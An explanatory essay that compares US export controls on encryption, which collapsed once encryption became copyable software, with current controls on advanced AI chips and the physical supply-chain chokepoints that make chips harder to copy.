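# Controlling AI Chips and Controlling Encryption: Whether Physical Hardware Makes the Difference

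## What the two kinds of control try to do

An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence. From the Cold War until January 2000, the United States restricted the export of strong encryption, which keeps messages secret. It largely gave up after encryption had become software that anyone could copy. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. Defenders of the chip controls distinguish them from the encryption controls by pointing out that a chip is a physical object, which few firms can make and nobody can download. Whether that difference is enough for the chip controls to succeed depends on what each control was meant to do and how people can get round it.

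### How a licence works

US law classes most controlled items as either munitions or dual-use items. Munitions are the items on the State Department's US Munitions List. Dual-use items are goods, programs or technology with both civilian and military uses, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses them.

An American company that wants to ship a dual-use machine to a factory abroad looks it up on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number, a technical description and a reason for control. If that reason applies to the destination, the company applies for a licence. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) describes the review process. Commerce has nine days to grant the application, refuse it, ask for more information or refer it to other departments, usually State,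 Defense and Energy. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal, and a department that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. Disagreements can go through three committees of rising rank and then to the president. The rules allow 90 days for all the steps before the president, though some requests pause the count.

Much of the system consists of exemptions from this procedure or extensions of it. A licence exception lets exporters who meet certain conditions ship without applying. For some items and destinations, BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial" an applicant should expect a refusal, while under case-by-case review the outcome is open. BIS also controls exports by customer. Its Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence even for goods that others in the same country can buy freely.

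Showing controlled source code to a foreign national in California can count as an export, even though the code never leaves the country. Under the foreign direct product rule, goods made abroad can also fall under US control if their maker used American technology, software or equipment. This lets the US government forbid a factory in Taiwan from making certain chips for a Chinese customer. Each criminal violation of the dual-use rules can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

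The list an item is on makes a large difference to its exporter. In *Export Controls* (1996), a National Research Council committee compared the two lists as they stood when encryption was moving from one to the other.

| | US Munitions List | Commerce Control List |
|---|---|---|
| What brings an item onto the list | "Inherently military" character, in broad categories | Performance figures |
| Time allowed for a decision | No limit | 120 days |
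| Grounds for refusal | Very general, such as the national interest | Specific, such as a high risk of diversion to a banned country |
| Comparable foreign products | Officials may ignore them | Officials must consider them |
| Appeal to a judge | No | Yes |

Commercial encryption was first controlled under the Munitions List and later moved to the Commerce list. AI chips have always been on the Commerce list, so their controls are based on measured performance. This makes the rules precise, but it also lets a chip designer work out exactly how much performance to remove to make a product exportable.

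### Encryption and the reading of foreign messages

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read them. The key is a string of bits (ones and zeros) that a published algorithm uses to scramble and unscramble the message. In older systems, sender and recipient share one secret key. In a public-key system, each user has a pair of keys and publishes one of them, so two strangers can write to each other securely over the internet without first meeting to exchange a secret.

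An eavesdropper who can find no flaw in the algorithm has to try keys until one works, and each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup> possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, and a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, far too many for any brute-force search. A rule that caps the key length of exported products therefore limits the effort needed to break their encryption. The State Department generally capped commercial products at 40 bits from 1992 until late 1996, when it handed responsibility for commercial encryption to the Commerce Department.

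The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, had an obvious interest in that cap and advised on licences. After talking to senior officials, the National Research Council committee concluded that the controls existed mainly to delay the spread of strong encryption around the world. The controls also let the government see what American companies were building and gave it some influence over their products, since a firm that wanted to sell abroad had to submit its product for review. No statute restricted the use of encryption inside the United States, but the export limits tended to affect products sold there too. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records computer companies' argument that they could not practicably make one product for Americans and another for everyone else.

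Law enforcement was another motive. The White House (1996) defended the controls partly by arguing that international criminal organisations could use encryption products to threaten the safety of Americans. For several years the government also promoted key escrow or key recovery, in which a third party can supply a spare key to investigators. Senior intelligence officials accepted that interception would become harder in the long run whatever they did, and they intended the controls to delay this rather than prevent it.

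The policy loosened in steps:

- Cold War: The United States and its partners in CoCom, the committee that coordinated Western embargoes against the Soviet bloc, treated encryption as a munition.
- 1977: The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard, a 56-bit cipher built on IBM technology, for its own unclassified data, and this encouraged businesses to use it widely, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996).
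- 1983: The State Department, which until then had required a separate licence for every export of cryptography, began to issue licences covering many foreign customers at once.
- 1992: Under an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, mass-market software with 40-bit keys passed to the Commerce Department's looser rules.
- 1993: The White House proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls with a spare key in escrow for law enforcement.
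- Late 1996: President Clinton moved all commercial encryption to the Commerce Department and allowed 56-bit exports by firms that undertook to develop a key recovery system within two years.
- 1998: The administration dropped that condition for 56-bit products, except to embargoed countries and those it listed as supporters of terrorism.
- September 1999: It announced that, after a technical review, companies could export encryption of any key length to private users in all but seven countries.
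- January 14, 2000: The Commerce Department issued the rules that put this into effect, with wider freedom for source code than it had first proposed.

Some controls on encryption remain on the books. What ended in 2000 was the attempt to keep strong encryption away from ordinary foreign users.

### AI chips and the lead in computing

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, a computer runs through huge amounts of data and adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Both consist mostly of simple arithmetic repeated many times, and an AI chip is a processor that does many of these operations in parallel. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia, which first sold such chips for drawing images on screens. Companies install them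 by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply the electricity and cooling the chips need and the fast connections that let many of them work on one task.

Compute is the computing power that this hardware provides. *Beyond Chips*, from the Washington think tank American Action Forum, explains that officials chose to control compute because it is scarce and comes through a supply chain that the United States and a few allies can influence, while China has plenty of data, manufacturing capacity and skilled people.

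According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), US officials wanted to keep the American lead in advanced chips and AI and to slow China's development of competing capabilities, including in defence and intelligence. They also pointed to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of putting commercial advances to military use. A commercial data centre may also serve the army, so restricting only military buyers would not achieve much. The controls therefore cover civilian customers too.

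How much the policy is supposed to achieve has never been quite settled. The October 2022 rules aimed to cut China off from the chips needed for supercomputing and AI, in the reading of CSIS's *Seismic Shift*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The American Action Forum thinks that controls of this kind can slow China but not stop it, and cites CoCom, which delayed the Soviet bloc's technology without preventing its acquisition. The record since 2022 fits neither description neatly, because the government has tightened some rules while licensing sales that it had earlier blocked:

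- October 2022: BIS required licences for exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips.
- October 2023: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the performance limits to catch chips that Nvidia had designed for China to fall just below the first ones.
- December 2024: BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, and to more chipmaking tools.
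- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips that also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models.
- May 2025: The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- August 2025: BIS approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a reduced chip for which it had imposed a licence requirement only months before, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.
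- January 2026: BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips, among them Nvidia's stronger H200, under conditions that the law firm Baker McKenzie summarised in *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.
- November 2026: BIS began to require licences for advanced chips, anywhere in the world, that the seller knows will go into data centres providing significant compute to companies based in China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

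The United States has also applied export controls to software again. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told the American AI developer Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026).

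### What would count as failure

Both policies are meant only to delay, but chip controls can tolerate more leakage than encryption controls could. A foreign ministry that obtained one good encryption program in 1995 could install it on every computer it owned. A laboratory that obtains one good AI chip gains very little, because training a leading model takes thousands of them. Whether chip controls are working therefore depends on how many controlled chips are in China and how good they are compared with what American firms are using at the time, not just on whether any are there.

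A control can end because the government changes its mind, perhaps under pressure from exporters or allies. It can also stop working while still in force, through diffusion, the spread of the technology to the people or countries the government wanted to exclude. The two are easy to confuse from outside, because governments often repeal a rule after it has stopped working, and exporters who want a rule repealed have an incentive to say it no longer works.

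Since 1969, Congress has told officials to consider one kind of diffusion, called foreign availability. An item meets this test when the target country can get a comparable one from outside the United States, in enough quantity and quality to make the control ineffective. Quantity and quality are sensible measures for other kinds of diffusion too. An excluded party might copy the item, as it could a file, make its own, or buy it from a foreign producer or a smuggler. It might borrow the item, which for compute means renting time on chips in someone else's data centre. Or it might learn to need less of it, by getting the same result from fewer or weaker chips.

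The claim that physical hardware makes the difference can then be tested against five routes around the controls: copying, making, buying elsewhere, borrowing and needing less. The test for each route is how much of the controlled capability gets through, how good it is, and how much the control delays it. The chip controls fail if the routes together give Chinese developers enough compute, soon enough, to erase the lead that the policy exists to protect. A single route could be enough, so each needs examining, starting with copying, which did the most to undo the controls on encryption.

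## How encryption became software and escaped control

### Cipher machines

For most of the Cold War, a government that wanted strong encryption built or bought a machine. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes a market with few manufacturers, whose best customers were governments. Those firms were the main suppliers to countries that could not make their own cipher equipment. Even the United States had licensed its Second World War field cipher, the M-209, from the Swiss firm Hagelin.

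Export licensing suited the trade in cipher machines. The munitions rules required an exporter to name the product and the actual customer for each sale, which was easy for a manufacturer that delivered physical equipment to a few customers. Civilian products were mostly crude voice scramblers, so officials could class all cryptography as a munition without hurting many businesses.

### A hardware standard that anyone could program

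Banks were among the first civilians to want better encryption. In 1971 Lloyds Bank in London asked IBM how to protect transactions made at cash-dispensing terminals, according to a declassified internal NSA history. IBM sent the bank Lucifer, a cipher by its researcher Horst Feistel. Meanwhile, the National Bureau of Standards, which set computer standards for the federal government, was looking for a single cipher to protect unclassified government data. Its first public call, in 1973, produced nothing suitable. The NSA then learned that Walter Tuchman of IBM was reworking Lucifer for general use. It gave him a security clearance and worked with him on the design, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

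NSA officials disagreed about whether to help at all. A good public standard might spread to Third World governments, drug traffickers and terrorists, making their messages harder to intercept. But the agency had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was intercepting the telephone calls of the US government and defence companies on a large scale, which was a reason to put protecting American communications first. Once the agency had decided to take part, it tried to limit the damage to interception by working with IBM to strengthen the cipher against every attack except trying all the keys, and by pressing for a shorter key, which led to the 56-bit compromise.

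DES works on 64 bits of data at a time. It reorders the bits, passes them through 16 rounds of substitution and reordering that depend on the key, and then reverses the first reordering. Someone with the key decrypts by running the same steps with the parts of the key in the opposite order, and neither encryption nor decryption needs special equipment.

The National Bureau of Standards' *Data Encryption Standard* (1977) required federal agencies to run the cipher in "hardware (not software) technology", such as a dedicated chip. A program on a general-purpose computer did not comply, and an agency that wanted to use one needed a waiver. The distinction between hardware and software was already slight, because the Bureau counted a microprocessor as hardware if its instructions sat in read-only memory. The 17-page document also gave the complete algorithm, and anyone could buy a copy from a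 government sales office in Virginia.

The National Bureau of Standards had good reasons to publish. In its *Guidelines for Implementing and Using the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (1981), it said a federal cipher had to be completely specified, available to all users and suppliers, exportable, and secure even against people who knew the algorithm. A cipher that met those conditions could win the trust of banks and work across many manufacturers' devices, but any competent programmer could also reproduce it. The Bureau came close to admitting this when it explained in the guidelines that anything programmable can carry out an algorithm.

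Programmers turned encryption into software without waiting for permission. Unix, an operating system from AT&T's Bell Laboratories, had been protecting passwords with a program that simulated the army's old M-209 machine. That program ran too fast, which helped anyone who was guessing passwords. *Slower Encryption*, a page from the University of North Carolina, explains that Unix switched to DES because it was slow in software, and ran it 25 times for each password. *Password Security* (Morris and Thompson, 1978) sets out the history of the scheme and is dated April 1978, only 15 months after the Bureau published the standard. *A Fast Version of the DES and a Password Encryption Algorithm* (Bishop, 1987), published through an institute at a NASA research centre, later showed how to make the software version fast.

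In *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1996) writes that the NSA believed DES would exist only in hardware, and probably misunderstood how much detail the Bureau would publish. He adds that the NSA has, off the record, called DES one of its biggest mistakes, and would not have agreed to it had it known that people could write DES software. This is second-hand, and Schneier names no sources. The NSA's own history, which is partly redacted, mentions no such misunderstanding in its account of DES, but it does confirm that some officials feared the cipher's spread from the start.

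Official standards were slow to accept encryption in software. The 1988 reissue of the National Bureau of Standards' *Data Encryption Standard* still specified electronic hardware. Until 1994, according to Schneier, the Bureau and its successor, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), validated only hardware and firmware (programs stored permanently in a device). NIST's *Revision of FIPS 46-1 DES as FIPS 46-2* allowed software from June 30, 1994, about 16 years after Unix had begun to use it.

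Twice in those years the government tried to put encryption back into hardware. In 1987 the NSA proposed replacing DES with secret ciphers supplied only in tamper-proof chips. Banks, which had invested heavily in DES, objected, and the government kept it. The Clipper chip of 1993, which had a spare key for investigators, also used a secret cipher. It became an official standard, but hardly anyone wanted it. Either scheme would have brought back something like the old trade in machines, because nobody can write a program from an algorithm they have never seen. But customers already had a published cipher that they trusted.

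### Research the government could not license

The NSA also tried to keep the underlying mathematics from spreading. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key encryption. Ronald Rivest of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed in 1977 with a practical method, known as RSA. That July an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to an engineering society that many papers for its upcoming cryptography symposium needed government approval under the arms export rules. He wrote on plain paper, but a journalist soon found out that he worked for the NSA, and the Senate decided to hold hearings.

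The agency's new director, Bobby Inman, then tried legislation. His lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict sensitive cryptologic material for up to five years, with prison sentences for people who disobeyed. The effort failed. He eventually obtained a voluntary arrangement under which researchers could submit papers for review before publication. The reviewers asked for very few changes.

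Diffie and Landau think this defeat shaped everything that came later. The government had lost control of what people could know about encryption, but it found it could still control what companies built and sold. It did this mainly through export rules, which worked as long as people got encryption inside products from companies that obeyed the law.

### PGP

A cipher machine has to be manufactured, sold and delivered, so a government can monitor the factory and inspect shipments at customs. Once an encryption program is written, anyone who has it can make a perfect copy for almost nothing, without a factory or a shipment. The Commerce Department eventually conceded much of this. Its Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, wrote in its *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) that some encryption exports were hard to detect because companies build encryption into other products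 and people can send software over the internet. One firm, BMC Engineering, had told the bureau that controls on encryption sold online were unenforceable because the seller could not check who the buyer was.

Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email, tested the controls on all these points. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, released it for free in 1991. In *Author's preface to the book* (1995), Zimmermann explained that he hurried because a crime bill before the Senate called on makers of communications systems to let the government read messages, and he feared that publishing such software would become illegal. PGP used ciphers from the open academic literature, with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. It soon spread abroad and became the usual way to encrypt email.

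A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated Zimmermann for a possible breach of the export rules. According to the Internet Hall of Fame, the investigation lasted three years and made PGP more popular, and Zimmermann thought so too. The government dropped the case without explanation. The Conversation's *A brief history of GnuPG* gives the date as January 11, 1996. A conviction would not have removed PGP from foreign computers. It also would not have stopped work on the program, because volunteers around the world had by then rewritten nearly all of Zimmermann's code. He thanked several of them in his preface, but later explained that he had left out Hal Finney because Finney lived in the United States, where prosecutors could easily reach him.

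The preface came from a book containing all of PGP's source code, the text that programmers write and a computer translates into a working program. MIT Press published it in 1995, in a typeface that scanners could easily read. Zimmermann reasoned that the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book available in libraries. He also knew that the State Department had already cleared Schneier's textbook, which also contained source code.

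He asked for the same clearance, but foreign readers did not have to wait for an answer. *Reconstructing PGP 2.6.1 Sourcecode by Scanning and OCR'ing the MIT-Press Book* (1995), a message from the University of Bremen, reported that the book was on sale in ordinary bookshops and that international distributors seemed to be ignoring its export warning. Its writer wanted to know whether German law allowed him to scan the code and put it online. Two years later, volunteers did this for a newer version, PGP 5.0. *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (Antonomasia, 1997), a message to a cryptography mailing list, described how they had legally taken the printed code to Europe and scanned it. About 80 people proofread the result, and it compiled into a working program.

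PGP had been circulating abroad for years before the book was scanned in 1997, and anyone who did not care about American law could download it. Muffett therefore gives the book too much credit when he writes, in *The PGPi scanning project*, that global access to strong encryption would not be where it is today without the scan. The scan produced a copy with a clean legal history, which according to the Bremen message had always been awkward to make outside the United States. It also made the rules look absurd, since officials were treating the same text as a publication on paper and as a weapon on a disk.

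### Bernstein and open source

Daniel Bernstein challenged that distinction in court. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he wanted to publish the code of a new encryption algorithm online. He refused to apply for a licence and argued that the requirement violated his right to free speech. He won in the district court and again, in 1999, before a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court. A larger panel then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the second ruling. The government issued looser rules before the rehearing, and Bernstein's challenge ended without a final decision. No higher court ever settled whether the export controls on source code were constitutional. Diffie and Landau think this suited the government because it feared that the Supreme Court would strike the controls down.

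Most software companies at that time kept their source code secret and sold only the compiled program, which is hard to alter. In open-source development, programmers publish the source code and let anyone change it. Until the mid-1990s, this was a practice of hobbyists and some researchers. Then businesses began to rely on open-source operating systems, partly because the systems' users fixed faults quickly.

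Diffie and Landau count open-source software among the main reasons the controls failed. The rules assumed a finished product from an identifiable company that could apply for a licence or pay a fine, but a loose group of programmers in many countries may have nobody to do either. Removing the encryption before export worked fairly well for ordinary software, but not for open source. If an open-source operating system left the United States without encryption, foreign programmers, over whom American law had little hold, could read the code, find where encryption belonged and add their own.

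### Forty years out of fifty

Still, Diffie and Landau estimate that the United States used export controls for fifty years to prevent the widespread use of encryption, and that the policy succeeded for forty of them. They wanted looser rules, so they had no reason to exaggerate its success.

Export controls also limited encryption within the United States, because computer companies seldom made a separate version for Americans. A typical company made more than half its sales abroad, and security left out of the exportable design was hard to add later. The two versions also had to communicate with each other, and selling a stronger one in America showed foreign customers that theirs was worse. Companies would have accepted these drawbacks if Americans had pressed harder for strong encryption, but few did.

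By the early 1990s, according to the NSA's history, DES was the most widely used encryption algorithm in the world and was common abroad despite the export restrictions. So the controls cannot have kept good encryption from foreigners who were determined to have it. But they did slow its arrival in the ordinary products that most people used, which made it easier for an intelligence agency to pick out messages worth recording. Interception equipment has to select them in a fraction of a second. Encryption marks a message as interesting when few people use it, but when many do, the interceptor has to store far too much, even if each message would be easy to break. Diffie and Landau think that encrypting just a few percent of the world's communications would have been a formidable obstacle, even with the weak 40-bit keys that the government allowed.

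On this view, the NSA could tolerate PGP as long as most people did not bother to use it. Encryption that a large American company switched on by default for millions of customers was a greater threat, and the government could enforce its export rules against such a company.

Even the figure of forty years probably overstates how well the controls worked. For much of that time hardly any civilians wanted encryption, and a ban on something few people want to buy is easy to maintain. Diffie and Landau themselves also point out that encryption was hard to build into communication systems and required heavy spending before it brought much benefit, because it protects people only if those they write to have it too.

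### What the January 2000 rules freed and kept

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) ended key length as the main test of what a company could export. It put the type of product and the type of buyer in its place. For encryption stronger than the levels already free of licensing, the main rules were these:

| | Private buyers abroad | Foreign governments |
|---|---|---|
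| Freely published source code | No review, but the exporter notifies the Bureau | Same |
| Retail products | One technical review | One technical review |
| Other finished products, such as equipment for large communications networks | One technical review | Licence required |

"Retail" covered products that companies sold widely and did not tailor to each customer. An exporter who asked for a review and got no reply within 30 days could ship to private buyers. Exporters still could not ship to the seven countries that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism: Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

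The largest retreat was on published source code, where officials kept a notification rule but stopped trying to decide who received the code. A programmer who gave code away only had to email the Bureau its web address or a copy by the time it went online. People in the seven barred countries could then download it, but the Bureau declared that posting code on the internet did not count as knowingly exporting it to them. Foreign companies could build the code into their own products without asking for a review.

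The US government kept tighter control over encryption for governments and networks. A telephone company abroad could buy any American encryption product to serve the general public, but it needed a licence to use one in a private network for a ministry. Diffie and Landau call the rules a clever compromise, because national communication systems were the main target of American interception. The government also continued to learn from export reviews what American companies were making.

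The Bureau maintained in 2001 that the controls still achieved their purpose because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption. Its own figures make that claim look weak. In the 2000 fiscal year it handled 1,094 licence applications. It approved 842, worth about $1.9 billion, refused nine, worth about $3 million, and returned the rest without a decision. These figures may understate what the rules prevented, since some exporters may not have applied because they expected a refusal. But a foreign ministry that could not get a licence for an American product could still use free software, or a retail product, with keys of any length.

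### Whether software alone explains the outcome

DES was running as a program by 1978, and the ideas behind public-key encryption were already in print, yet the controls on encryption lasted another two decades. If being able to copy encryption as software had been enough to end them, they should have collapsed much earlier.

In the 1990s, many more people had a reason to want encryption, because shops and banks began to do business over the internet, where strangers could read messages in transit. Diffie and Landau name the internet as the most conspicuous cause of the government's retreat. They say it created a demand for encryption that officials could not ignore and made the movement of information harder than ever to control. Because both happened in the same few years, we cannot tell from the history of encryption how much either would have done alone.

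The government's own interests were also shifting. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but manufacturers would not include strong encryption while the export rules discouraged it. Because officials had argued publicly about crime, their proposals had shifted towards the needs of the police, who want to read particular suspects' messages under a court order. Intelligence agencies wanted to secretly scan traffic in bulk, so they argued less for the proposals as these became less useful to them.

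The NSA also changed its position, at least in part. According to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), from the mid-1990s it moved from delaying encryption in communications networks to helping private companies inside the United States secure theirs, knowing that its surveillance targets could use the same protection. The article attributes this shift to changes in the communications industry and the Defense Department's new mission after the Cold War. Lobbying by American companies and the relaxation of controls in Europe pushed the government in the same direction. Software explains at most part of the NSA's shift, and it does not fully explain the lobbying or the relaxation in Europe.

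Some opponents of the controls doubted that the government had really lost. Muffett quotes the cryptographer Ian Grigg, who called the relaxation "a tactical withdrawal from ground that wasn't sustainable". Restrictions on sales to governments survived, which fits this description quite well. But Grigg also conceded that officials could no longer keep the other controls, and events soon supported him. A few weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. Even at such a favourable moment, neither the Bush administration nor any other member of Congress supported him, and he quietly gave up.

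Software and demand probably weakened the controls in different ways. From the late 1970s, the controls could not keep encryption from a determined foreigner, because software could be copied. They still kept encryption out of everyday products, but demand made this expensive. Demand could have grown just as fast if encryption had stayed inside machines. American manufacturers would then have complained about lost sales, and the government might well have given in. But while the rules stood, a foreign buyer would have needed a supplier with a factory, because eighty volunteers with a scanner could not have made the machine.

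## Why advanced AI chips are hard to copy

An AI chip, like an encryption program, begins as a computer file. But a factory has to make the chip from that file before it can compute anything, and some of the machines needed to do so come from a single company. A stage of production is a chokepoint if it has so few suppliers that whoever controls them can cut off everyone downstream. Copying an advanced AI chip would require getting past several chokepoints.

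### Design

Nvidia designs AI chips but has no chip factories. It had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a report by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and research institutes.

Engineers describe a new chip's circuits in code. Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns this code into a layout of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and the wires between them. Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026) estimate in *EDA Market Primer* that three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, hold over 85% of the EDA market. A flagship chip has 50 billion to 200 billion transistors. Its layout must obey more than 25,000 rules in the "3-nanometre" generation of manufacturing (a name that no longer matches any measurement on the chip). Checking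 takes most of the design time, because a mistake that reaches the factory costs $50 million to $100 million to correct and delays the chip by six to twelve months.

EDA tools are programs, so people can steal them, but a stolen copy would go out of date in a way that a stolen encryption program does not. Chip factories and EDA companies start working together on the files that describe a new generation about two years before it enters production. The factories also tell customers which tools must approve a finished design. Someone with an old copy would lack the new files and would still need a factory.

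### Lithography

The factory builds up the chip in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon with room for many chips. For each layer, a lithography machine shines light through or off a mask, a plate that carries the pattern, and shrinks the image onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. A formula called the Rayleigh criterion gives the size of the smallest feature (CD) that the machine can print:

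CD = k<sub>1</sub> × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how well the optics gather and focus it, and k<sub>1</sub> covers the rest of the process. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and reach an NA of about 1.35 by keeping water between the lens and the wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, with an NA of 0.33 in the standard model. If k<sub>1</sub> is 0.3 for both, the DUV machine can print features of about 43 nanometres and the EUV machine about 12. A factory can get finer patterns from a DUV machine by splitting one layer into several exposures, but this takes more masks and steps, and more can go wrong.

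Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. To produce EUV light, the machine fires laser pulses at droplets of tin up to 60,000 times a second, turning each droplet into plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun (ASML, *Our business strategy*). Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so the machine focuses it with mirrors that have more than 100 precisely made layers. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) puts the price of a machine at $250 million and the number of parts at more than 100,000. According to the same source, if one of the mirrors were as large as Germany, its biggest bump would be less than a millimetre high.

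Even ASML cannot make these machines quickly. All its optics come from one German supplier, Carl Zeiss SMT, whose capacity limits how many machines ASML can build. ASML warns investors in its *Strategic report* that it would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss could not supply it for a long period. The newer High-NA EUV machines cost up to $400 million each, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML's $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026). Zeiss needs months to machine each mirror for them, then tests the mirrors in a purpose-built vacuum chamber with over 100,000 parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*. A rival would therefore have to copy the measuring equipment as well as the machine.

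EUV lithography took decades to develop. ASML introduced its standard EUV series in 2013 and shipped the first model meant for mass production in 2018. Intel finished installing the first commercial High-NA machine in 2024, and ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* reports that in 2026 Intel became the first company to ship mass-produced processors made with High-NA. Getting from installation to shipped processors took two years, even though ASML makes the machine and Intel is one of the world's most experienced chip companies.

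ASML recorded sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to its *Financial performance*. It had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and perhaps by another 30% in 2028. By October 2026 it expected that even these increases would not fully meet demand, according to Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026).

### Etching, deposition and yield

Lithography only prints the pattern. The factory first deposits a thin film of material on the wafer, and after printing it etches away whatever the pattern leaves exposed. It may also fire charged atoms into the silicon to change its electrical behaviour. The factory repeats this for every layer, so a wafer goes through hundreds of steps and can take up to six months to finish. The leading suppliers of non-lithography machines are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo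 Electron in Japan. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) names these four and ASML as the top equipment companies.

A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC in Taiwan is by far the largest, with 72.5% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung of South Korea had 5.9% and SMIC of China 5.4%. These figures include simple chips for cars and household goods, so they understate TSMC's share of advanced AI chips. But Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre chips to market in early 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026).

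A factory with the right machines can still fail to make chips at a reasonable cost, because small errors quickly reduce its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Suppose a chip goes through 500 steps, and any failure ruins it. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, fewer than one chip in a hundred survives. At 99.9%, about 61% survive, and at 99.99%, about 95%. This example is simplified, since in real factories some defects are harmless and some steps are riskier than others. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* reports that Samsung, which has been making chips for decades, is still trying to improve its 2-nanometre yield.

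Engineers raise yield by running wafers, tracing each defect to its cause and adjusting the machines. Much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and is hard to write down. ASML says engineers with the right expertise are scarce and usually can't be hired from other industries, so it trains its own. That training takes longer as its machines become more complex.

### Memory, packaging and the data centre

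A processor can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of thin memory chips stacked and wired together vertically. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. SK Hynix had more than half of the market in 2025.

Packaging joins the memory to the processor. In TSMC's method, CoWoS, both sit side by side on a base with very fine wiring. A fault at this stage can waste a good processor and the expensive memory beside it. TSMC has raised its monthly targets to 125,000 wafers for CoWoS and 165,000 for 3-nanometre production, according to Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC. Another company would have to learn packaging too if it wanted to make complete AI chips, since a processor without its memory would be idle much of the time for lack of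 data.

The finished chips go into servers in data centres. An eight-chip Nvidia server from the H100 generation draws 10.2 kilowatts, so Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 such chips needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling, storage and networking. A data centre can cover several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars, and it needs permits and a supply of electricity. Only about 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023. There are surely more now, but data centres of that size are still hard to hide.

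### Comparing chips with encryption software

Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. It is detectable, because large clusters need a lot of space and power. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure their performance. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated. They rate compute "high" on all four properties, but rate algorithms "low" on detectability and excludability. To show how hard algorithms are to control, they cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict RSA, a public-key encryption method.

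These ratings are the researchers' own judgements. Several of them worked for OpenAI, and Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, their summary of the report, call suspicion on that ground healthy. Encryption software was not among the things they rated, but it is easy to apply the same four tests to it:

| Property | AI chips | Encryption software |
|---|---|---|
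| Detectable | Yes for large clusters, no for a few chips in a suitcase | No. It runs on any computer and travels over the internet. |
| Excludable | Yes. Two people cannot use the same computing power at once. | Only until someone publishes or leaks it |
| Quantifiable | Yes, in both number and performance | Half. Key length measures strength, but nobody can count the copies. |
| Concentrated supply | Yes, with one main supplier at several stages | Half. A few companies supplied most everyday products, but any good programmer could write a substitute. |

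The encryption controls lasted as long as they did partly because officials could base them on a simple number and apply them to a few large American companies.

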